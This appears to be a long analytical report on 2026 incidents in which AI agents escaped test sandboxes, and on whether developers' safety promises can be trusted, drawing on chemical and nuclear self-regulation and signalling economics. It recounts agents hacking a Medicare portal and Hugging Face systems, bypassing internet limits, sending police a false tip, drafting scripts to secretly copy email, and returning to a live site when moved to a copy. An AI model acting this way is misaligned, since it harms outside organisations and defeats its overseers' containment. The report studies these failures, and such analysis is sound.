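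OpenAI says it had regarded the episode as another example of misalignment like those in its earlier safety reports, and it denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation. Its explanation may well be true, but a general account of how models misbehave did not help a moderator who was deleting pages without knowing who was writing them. OpenAI has since accepted that it needs standards for reporting particular incidents.

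The Australian case was smaller and better documented. In June an OpenAI agent was researching spending on medicines for an internal test. When a Medicare statistics portal blocked its access to some information, the agent hacked the portal and read non-public files. Ministers called the impact relatively minor, and neither they nor OpenAI found that the agent had accessed personal records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

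### The September escape and later disclosures

OpenAI's next sandbox failure, on 20 September, began with an incorrect DNS setting. An agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and had reported the incident by 25 September.

The incidents disclosed since October did less damage. Anthropic revealed that on 18 July a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and that the police website had marked the tip as spam. In November, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider but had never run them. Neither incident was a sandbox escape, but the disclosures suggest that developers have begun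 to publish near misses and minor embarrassments, which they seldom did before July.

### How long the public waited

The delays below are calculations from the published dates. Where a source gives only a month or a season, the delay is a range.

| Case | What the developer or tester had claimed or intended | When it happened | Developer's first sign | When the public learned, and from whom | Event to public | First sign to public |
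|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, as in OpenAI's technical report | Isolation from the internet and internal systems | 11–13 July | Late May | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI, which named itself | 5 days for the attack, 10 for the culprit | About 8 weeks |
| Claude in Irregular's tests, as in Anthropic | No internet access | From April | 23 July | 30 July, from Anthropic | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 7 days |
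| Meta's model, as in Associated Press | No intended internet access | No date published | No date published | 5 August, from Meta | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini, as in Associated Press | A contained hacking test | May | No date published | 18 September, from Google after a Wall Street Journal inquiry | About 4 months | Unknown |
| German wiki, as in The Indian Express and Reuters | Controlled web access | From May | June, if the researchers are right | 4 September, from Reuters and outside researchers | 3 to 4 months | 2 to 3 months, on the same assumption |
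| Medicare portal, as in Information Age | Web research, with no permission to hack | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 24 September, from Australia's prime minister | 97 days | 43 days |
| UK institute's test, as in Associated Press | A simulated network | Summer | No date published | 23 October, from Anthropic | 2 to 5 months | Unknown |
| OpenAI training run, as in Press Trust of India | A network built to survive a single failure | 20 September | On or soon after 20 September | By 25 September, from OpenAI | 5 days at most | 5 days at most |

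Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, gives enough detail to break down the 97 days. OpenAI did not notice the intrusion for up to 54 of them. It then took 29 days to tell the agency concerned, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It sent the notification to a mailbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later.

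The Australian government was responsible for the last 14 days of the delay. The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach for nine days, and the documents show that officials worried OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. OpenAI deserves criticism for its 29 days, but criticism of the whole delay should include the government.

Anthropic published an account a week after its first suspicion, and within four days it had told the organisations it could reach. OpenAI was about as quick in September. So a company can disclose quickly, at least if it has decided to. OpenAI had more to sort through in the Medicare case, where its review covered "billions" of runs, but 29 days is still a long time to leave a government agency unaware of a security hole in its server.

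However, all the quick disclosures came after Hugging Face had put the whole industry under scrutiny, so they are weak evidence of what developers would do under less scrutiny. Slow detection also often caused longer delays than slow publication. Anthropic published within seven days of its first suspicion, but its earliest incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months.

### Whether the sandboxes were simply badly built

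Many security specialists would read this record as a list of ordinary mistakes. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) separates the case in which agents exploited a flaw from the misconfigured tests, and traces most of the year's "escape" headlines to weak points in infrastructure. On this view, the remedy is competent engineering, and the incidents don't discredit sandboxing itself.

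The argument fits the Irregular cases well. The route to the internet was open, so Claude did not have to defeat a barrier, and it got into real organisations with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. The September escape also started with a wrong setting. Even in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had let many tests depend on one shared service, and it resumed hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over that service.

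The Hugging Face case is harder to blame on carelessness alone, because the agents used previously unknown flaws that routine updates would not have fixed. Agents also gained full control of the virtual machine surrounding their sandbox, so two kinds of barrier failed. Repairs completed on 6 July kept the agents off the internet for about two days. Defence in depth is the usual answer to unknown flaws, but it takes much more engineering work than getting the settings right.

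OpenAI's own figures make it hard to accept its claim that the incident was an outlier, arising from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" that included impossible tasks and very persistent models. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also says that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended, so impossible tasks are likely to recur.

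In October, the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately provoked similar behaviour. It gave about 40 agents an impossible assignment and told them never to give up, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian summary of a BleepingComputer report. The agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for confidential records. When the researchers moved the work to a local copy of the site, some agents noticed and returned to the live one. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. Because the instructions were extreme, the experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, but it suggests that the behaviour is not limited to one OpenAI research model.

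The misconfiguration argument is right that 2026 did not prove sandboxing hopeless. In the cases with a published cause, no model crossed a boundary that had no connection to the outside. But the argument offers little support for the developers' promises. If sound sandboxes are possible and these companies did not have them, that is a reason to doubt the companies. The September failure adds to that doubt, because OpenAI had strong reason by then to check its settings. The promises depend on whether a developer can keep a sandbox sound through months of changes, and the evidence on testing bears on that question.

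### What the developers can say for themselves

Much of the evidence against OpenAI comes from the company itself. The public knows about the alert of 27 June and the decision to keep the test running only because OpenAI described them in its technical report. Its disclosure in July prompted Anthropic's search, and Meta's announcement came six days after Anthropic's. Two victims also learned from Anthropic's search about intrusions they had not detected.

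The companies have also revised their descriptions of what happened. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later updated its description to include its agents' limited use of four accounts on outside services. He argues that dated corrections are a sign of healthy reporting and that silent changes would be the failure. That seems right, and companies will publish fewer corrections if critics treat each one as an admission of guilt.

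Developers also point out that these were mostly tests in which they had deliberately reduced the safeguards. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did. These are the companies' own findings, but they are plausible, and a customer should not assume that a released chatbot will behave like an unrestrained research model. The findings do not excuse the sandbox failures, because the sandboxes were supposed to contain the models without those safeguards.

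Punishing companies that disclose incidents could lead them to disclose less. OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over an incident that the public understands largely through the company's own report, and a rival's lawyers may conclude that it is safer not to search old transcripts. Regulators could lower that risk by penalising late or missing reports more heavily than the incidents themselves. This would have favoured Anthropic in July, but it would have helped OpenAI over the wiki, or Google, much less, because neither had spoken publicly before reporters became involved.

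### Why the true number is higher

The published cases are a lower bound, because an incident is counted only if someone detects it, identifies the developer and makes it public. Victims often fail to notice incidents. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed Claude's activity, and Australia is investigating why its security agencies missed the Medicare intrusion, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*.

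Within days of the wiki story, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had reached 12 more websites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who were still searching and finding more. These searches work best on public sites, where the agents leave visible posts. An intrusion into a private company's server leaves traces that only the company or the developer can see.

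It can also be hard to tell which developer's agents were involved. Transluce, a research laboratory, found signs that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government archive in May and June. It thought the attempts resembled the behavior of OpenAI's agents but could not confidently link them to the company. Developers' own reviews can miss incidents too. Anthropic's July review covered hacking tests, so it would not have caught the false police tip, which came from a different kind of exercise.

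A developer may have reported no incidents because its sandboxes are excellent or because it never looked for incidents. xAI does not appear in the Associated Press timeline, but this is not evidence in its favour unless xAI publishes a review like Anthropic's, stating how many runs it searched and what it searched for.

Some alarming reports turn out not to involve intrusions, though. Australian officials initially named three other websites that OpenAI's agents might have affected, but later concluded that the agents had used all three normally. California's allegation of some 80 incidents also remains unconfirmed, because the state has not yet produced the list.

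## Whether earlier safety promises were kept

Promises to sandbox models are new, and the record of incidents that could show whether developers kept them is incomplete. Developers have made other safety promises since 2023, and the deadlines for several have passed. These are only indirect evidence about containment, since a company that publishes its documents on time may still have poor network security. The most informative are those that, like containment promises, are expensive to keep and depend on work that outsiders can't see.

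### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own systems to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

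Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies by breaking the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. The two researchers agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

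The average was 53 per cent. Among the companies that signed the Accord in 2026, OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Meta 67 and Nvidia 50. xAI never made the 2023 commitments, so it has no score.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, and no company got full marks. Only Anthropic had published evidence of an insider-threat programme. Of the eight commitments, this is the closest to containment. Both depend on access controls and a sound network boundary, but weight security stops people from taking the model out of the company's network, while containment stops the model from getting out by itself.

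A zero means only that the researchers found no public proof, and Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could weaken it. But at least one company satisfied each of the weight-security indicators, so the others could probably have published more without much danger.

High scores also need careful interpretation. The best-scoring commitment, at 92 per cent, concerned watermarks and similar labels for AI-generated audio and images, but many companies earned full marks because they made no audio or image models. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but each had good commercial reasons to do so anyway. The study also cannot show that any company changed its behaviour because of a commitment. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group averaged 45 per cent, but the researchers suspect that the commitments already suited how the first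 group did business.

OpenAI had the highest score, and about 18 months after the scoring period ended, its agents broke into Hugging Face. One case proves little, but the score measured what a company had published about a wide range of activities, most of them unrelated to network security, so it would be a mistake to use it to predict whether a sandbox will contain a model.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

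Governments arranged a second set of commitments for a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twenty companies signed them. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had still not published a framework by November 2025. The six companies that later signed the Accord are all among the twelve that had.

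The content of the frameworks is weaker evidence than their publication. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve in December 2025 on 65 criteria, using risk management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers think may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious complaint is that the commitments are often too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, so its score is out of date.

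It is also often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). The paper says Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 have committed to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

The strongest promise in the Seoul text is that a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the model's risks below the thresholds. However, each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them.

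### Kept, broken, rewritten or too vague

Meta kept its promise to publish a framework. It released the document on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, and the date on it is enough to confirm this. The promise was also easy to keep, because Meta could satisfy it with a framework that committed the company to very little.

Zhipu, a Chinese developer that signed the same text, broke the same promise. It had published no framework nine months after the deadline.

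OpenAI's pledge of computing power is harder to judge. In July 2023 the company said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to alignment research on future superintelligent systems. It set up a team to do the work. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and that the team's allocation never came close to 20 per cent.

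If that report is right, OpenAI broke the pledge as most people understood it. The company could reply that the four years run until July 2027 and that alignment work by other teams counts. Outsiders can't settle the argument, even though the pledge contained a number, because only OpenAI could see how much computing power it had in total and how much each project used.

Anthropic rewrote its best-known promise before the time came to keep it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first framework of this kind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 text on having to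 "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote of no longer wanting to bind the company in advance. Anthropic had not announced reaching the point where it would have to pause, so there is no known breach, but anyone who had relied on the pledge lost its protection before it was ever used.

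Other developers have loosened their frameworks in a similar way. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would announce it publicly.

Some promises are too vague for anyone to say whether they were kept. In 2023 the companies committed "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on Meta's platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Another scorer could reasonably have refused the point. A company should get little credit for a promise this vague, whether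 or not it is scored as kept.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

AI developers have had only three years to keep or break these promises. Older industries have tried self-regulation, in which an industry writes and polices its own rules, for much longer. In one of them, the law had already required companies to publish the data needed to judge it.

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Its main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much a company had to reduce its pollution. One of the association's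 board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions reports plants had to file with the US Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

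A big plant emits more than a small one, so the researchers also adjusted for size. For each sector and year, they predicted a plant's emissions from its number of employees, *s*, using α + β₁*s* + β₂*s*². They measured the plant's relative performance as the difference between its actual and predicted emissions, then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

Members improved more slowly than non-members. The companies that joined tended to be dirtier, larger and better known than others in their sectors. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. They therefore hesitate to claim that the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped members cut emissions faster.

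The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a trade association could have pointed to real progress while its members lagged behind. Similarly, if the whole AI field is improving at some aspect of safety, one developer's improvement does not show that its commitment had any effect.

King and Lenox's explanation is that membership can work as a smoke screen. Companies that would have responded differently to public pressure all adopt the same code, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell which companies are careful. Signatures on the Accord have the same effect, since six companies with very different networks all endorsed the same paragraph.

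Sandbox escapes are more like accidents than like emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), found that Responsible Care did reduce accidents at members' plants. The results may differ from those for emissions because an accident is harder to hide than steady pollution and more expensive for the company. A sandbox escape that damages a stranger's server could give the developer the same incentive to prevent escapes, but only if somebody traces the escape to its source.

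### The nuclear operators' institute

The American nuclear industry is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and that December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) draws on more than a hundred interviews to describe how poor safety practices were before the accident and how much INPO changed them. The title refers to the plants' operators, who could all be threatened by another bad accident at any one plant.

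The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a model for oil companies. According to its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), INPO inspected every site every two years with teams of about 20 people, some borrowed from other operators. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including two on site. INPO graded each plant from 1 to 5, and a 5 led to a shutdown. At an annual meeting, its president revealed the grades to the chief executives of all 26 operators in a private room, and the head of any company with a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

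A poor INPO grade was expensive as well as embarrassing, because the industry's mutual insurer could see the grades and charged badly rated plants more. An operator that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance. INPO also told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, about serious problems. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet", since INPO could be polite to a failing operator while both sides knew the regulator might step in.

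INPO needed years to gain this authority. According to slides by Wallace for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, some members challenged it during its first five years. Its formative test came at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where inspectors had reported pervasive safety problems since 1984 and some employees slept on the job. In 1988, after a shutdown, INPO helped force out the operator's leaders.

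The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) disputed the success story, arguing that the regulator favoured the industry and had left some high-priority safety issues unresolved for nearly 20 years. The criticism is mainly of the regulator, but INPO relied on the regulator for much of its power.

INPO also kept its grades secret from the public. This probably made operators more candid, but people who lived near a plant could not find out its grade. A similar system for AI could make sandboxes safer and still give customers and legislators little help in judging a particular company's promise.

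### Regulators' attention

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when organisations keep a promise to police themselves, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance histories were significantly less likely to keep it.

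The finding about threats can be reconciled with King and Lenox's conclusion that self-regulation needs sanctions if regulators have the power to punish but don't keep threatening to use it. A company that makes a promise only to end an investigation has a reason to stop trying once the investigation ends, while one that expects regular inspections has to keep trying. Ruvinsky writes in *Virtue or Else* that regulators' "watchful eyes" count for more than their "shaking fists", and reports Short's view that activists can do some of the watching. Volunteers did this in September when they searched the web for OpenAI's agents.

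In an earlier paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found that facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal pollution events afterwards, and that regulators then inspected them less. But the improvement appeared only at facilities with clean records. Regulators should therefore not give a company with a bad record lighter scrutiny in return for a new promise.

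Applying this to AI developers takes some care because the public record of AI incidents depends on what developers choose to disclose. Regulators in these studies had compliance records that did not depend on the facilities' own disclosures.

### Which conditions frontier AI meets

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King later summarised what effective programmes have in common: outside pressure, such as the threat of government regulation; clear, impartial compliance checks; and a forum where members can revise the rules. In the nuclear case, some other circumstances made cooperation easier.

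| Condition | US nuclear operators | US chemical companies in the 1990s | Frontier AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can measure performance | Yes, through inspections by INPO and the regulator | Yes, through emissions reports required by law | Only in part, mostly by invitation |
| Somebody can punish a poor performer | Regulator can close a plant; insurer can charge more | Little risk of punishment within the programme | General law and new state laws; no federal licence to lose |
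| One company's failure hurts the others | Strongly | Yes, since the public blamed the whole industry | To some extent |
| Few companies, with limited competition | 26 operators in a regulated market | About 180 members, in competition | About half a dozen, in intense competition |

There are few frontier developers, and the investigations that followed the Hugging Face attack extended well beyond OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, publishes technical guidance. Its members averaged 74 per cent in Wang and colleagues' study, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies. The difference may only mean that the companies that joined were already inclined to take part in such efforts.

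AI developers lack what gave INPO its force. No regulator with the power to close a research cluster backs their promises, and they have no shared insurer that sees a safety grade. The Accord's auditors and the embedded evaluators admitted under the 2026 pledges could do some of the inspecting. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists independence among the features of an effective model. For INPO, that meant independence from its own board and members as well as from the regulator. INPO's history suggests that a similar body for AI would need several years before it could win a serious dispute with a member.

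Measurement would be quicker to fix. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care's results were weak because Congress had passed a law, before the programme began, requiring plants to report their emissions. A comparable law for AI would require every developer to report how many training and test runs it had searched for boundary crossings and how many crossings it had found.

### Learning or backing out

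Companies that revise a promise usually say they have learned something. When Anthropic (2026) announced its new policy, it said more than two years of experience had taught it a great deal about the benefits and shortcomings of the old one. According to Zvi's critical review of the change, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change and was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, maintains that making such specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

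The argument has some merit. In 2023 nobody knew much about the models of 2026, and a rule written that early can require pointless work or miss the real danger. But when a company replaces a commitment with an aspirational goal, outsiders lose evidence they could have used to judge the company.

A reader can test a revision by comparing the old and new texts to find what the company may do now that it could not do before, then asking what the company learned after making the promise that justifies this freedom. A good justification is a fact, such as the discovery that a safeguard was useless. Two bad signs are a reason that was already obvious when the company made the promise and a change that came just before the promise would have begun to constrain the company.

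The chemical industry passes this test fairly well. In 2002 the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* reported that an industry representative had answered criticism of Responsible Care by saying that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. These changes left members less freedom and gave outsiders more to check.

Anthropic's removal of the pause pledge does worse. The company could then keep developing models without the safeguards it had once considered necessary, and its main reason was competition. Anthropic already knew about competition in 2023, because its original policy discussed what to do about a reckless rival and envisioned loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency. It later learned how much the pledge might hurt it and how little governments would do to restrain its competitors. Those are understandable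 reasons for wanting to drop the pledge, but the pledge was meant to hold despite them.

Anthropic does better on openness. It explained the change publicly, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes a dated list of earlier versions and new sections on published risk reports and external review. By July the policy had reached Version 3.4, so anyone quoting it needs to check the version number. Despite this openness, Anthropic's remaining promises deserve less weight wherever keeping them would put the company behind a rival.

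In an earlier revision, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its security standard for model weights had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research criticised the company for weakening the standard at the last minute. Anthropic may have had a sound technical reason, since an employee who works directly with the weights is very hard to stop, but that reason would have been more convincing if the company had made the change a year earlier.

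OpenAI will probably face the same test over its offline policy, which lasts only until it considers its safeguards adequate. If it publishes what it changed and lets outsiders attack the new boundary before reconnecting its models, it will appear to have learned. If it reconnects them in the same month that a rival releases a better model, with only its own assurance that the safeguards are adequate, readers would be right to count the promise as one that OpenAI withdrew when keeping it began to hurt its business.

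## What developers gain and lose commercially from safety claims

A company can make money by calling its sandbox secure, whether the sandbox is excellent or leaky. This commercial interest doesn't make the claim false, but it makes the claim less useful for telling good sandboxes from bad ones. A company's words and actions are informative to the extent that a careful company would be more likely than a careless one to say or do the same. Economists have studied this problem for decades, and two of their papers help in judging developers' promises and pauses.

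### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff, whether or not it is true. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from it. In their model, a sender knows a fact and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action. In their main example, the fact is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants an action that matches the number, while the sender wants one that is higher by a fixed amount, *b*, which measures the sender's bias.

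Suppose the number is the quality of a sandbox and *b* is 0.1, so the developer wants outsiders to rate its sandbox 0.1 higher than its true quality. It cannot credibly report the exact quality, because outsiders would expect it to exaggerate, but it can credibly say whether the quality is above or below 0.3. Outsiders then assume the midpoint of the range, which is 0.65 if the developer says "above" and 0.15 if it says "below". A developer whose sandbox rates exactly 0.3 would like them to assume 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints. Any developer with a worse sandbox does better by saying "below", and any developer with a better one does better by saying "above", so none gains by lying. As the bias grows, the messages become less informative, and once *b* reaches 0.25, outsiders learn nothing from them.

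A developer talking to the public about containment is probably heavily biased, since it wants to look as safe as possible whatever the truth. It may be more candid with a business customer it hopes to keep for years, because that customer will leave if the product turns out much worse than described. Laws against misleading investors also punish some false statements, so a false claim in a share prospectus is usually riskier for the developer than the same claim in a blog post.

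A costly signal is an act that costs a careful company less than a careless one. The idea comes from Michael Spence (1973), who asked in *Job Market Signaling* why employers pay more for education if they can't see how productive an applicant is. In his example, one kind of worker is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units then raises a worker's pay by 1, but it costs the less productive worker 1.5 and the more productive worker 0.75, so only the more productive worker gets them. Employers can therefore tell the two apart by their education, even if it taught them nothing.

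Delaying a release can signal that a developer is careful because the delay costs a careful developer less than a careless one. A high cost alone is not enough. A careful developer may lose less because it will use the time to fix flaws that would hurt it later, while a careless developer would gain nothing from the wait. But a company whose model isn't ready also loses little by delaying, and a rich company can afford a delay whether it is careful or not.

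### A worked example

A reader might think a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. The percentages below are invented to show how the reasoning works, since nobody has measured how often careless AI developers make promises.

| What the developer does | Share of careful developers that would do it | Share of careless developers that would do it | Chance that this developer is careful |
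|---|---|---|---|
| Promises secure sandboxes | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Makes no such promise | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| Accepts a costly delay | 60% | 15% | 80% |
| Refuses the delay | 40% | 85% | 32% |
| Announces a delay that nobody can check | 60% | 50% | 55% |

Suppose a developer is as likely to be careful as not. If 95% of careful developers and 90% of the others make the promise, hearing it raises the probability that the developer is careful from 0.5 to only about 0.51, or 95 / (95 + 90). If 60% of careful developers and 15% of the others delay, a delay raises that probability to 0.8, or 60 / (60 + 15). Silence is more informative than the promise, because nearly every developer makes the promise.

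The last row assumes that more of the careless developers would announce a delay if they didn't have to go through with it. The announcement then loses most of its value as a signal, even though careful developers behave as before.

The conclusion also depends on the reader's initial estimate. A reader who has reviewed the incidents of 2026 might begin with a 20 per cent chance that a developer is careful, or odds of 1 to 4. The delay is four times as common among careful developers as among others, so seeing it multiplies the odds by four and raises the estimate to 50 per cent. The promise would raise the same reader's estimate from 20 per cent to 21.

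### Reassurance, alarm and failure

Safety claims help developers sell AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Anthropic depends heavily on a few such customers, two of which supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025 without long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Insurers also base their prices partly on what they believe about a client's controls, so a company that seems safe may pay less for cover.

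Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 gave it another reason to seem safe. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised more than $107 billion by selling shares at $83 each and through a private sale to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic will need investors' confidence for years. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

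Anthropic can accept a delay that public shareholders dislike, because its seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the vote and a trust elects four of the seven directors. But the founders also own about 10 per cent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They would therefore lose a great deal of money if the share price fell.

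OpenAI is still private but needs investors just as much. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) says that two people told Reuters in October that OpenAI was hurrying to secure commitments before Anthropic listed. It was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. One of the sources said OpenAI had told investors that its growth had accelerated since the launch of GPT-6 Astra and that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion.

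Developers can also profit from warning that their own models are dangerous. Such warnings advertise how powerful the models are, and they may lead to rules that burden less prepared rivals, which critics see as a route to regulatory capture.

So far there is little sign that visible safety failures drive away a developer's customers or staff, though one would expect them to. OpenAI was describing faster growth three months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's listing was the largest in history, although its models had broken into several organisations during tests. Anthropic does warn investors in its prospectus that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

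These companies might have grown faster without the incidents. But an escaped test model usually harms people other than the developer's customers, who keep using the product as before. Developers therefore have more commercial reason to build a reliable chatbot than a reliable sandbox.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), Semafor's technology editor, disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. He has spent years weighing corporate claims, and he judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

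Anthropic's warnings can be true even if it profits from them, just as a locksmith's warnings about burglary can be true even though they bring in business. Developers profit from saying that their models are safe as well as from saying that they are dangerous, so if profit made a claim false, both claims about the same model would be false.

A developer's commercial interest in making safety claims raises the amount of evidence a reader should want, because it makes the developer more likely to call a sandbox sound when it isn't. Suppose a reader starts out thinking a sandbox is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and an inspector with no stake in the company would approve 95 per cent of sound sandboxes and 10 per cent of unsound ones. The inspector's approval would raise the reader's confidence that the sandbox is sound to about 90 per cent. If the developer would also approve 95 per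 cent of its sound sandboxes, but 90 per cent of its unsound ones, its approval would raise that confidence to only about 51 per cent. This doesn't show that the developer is lying, but the reader would need evidence from another source to be more confident.

One way to check whether a warning is commercially motivated is to ask whether the speaker gave it before they could profit from it. Amodei passes this test reasonably well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he points to work on AI risks that he joined in 2016, about five years before he and his colleagues started Anthropic. This makes it harder to believe that he invented the concern to sell Claude. It doesn't show that his estimate of the danger is right, or that Anthropic handles it well.

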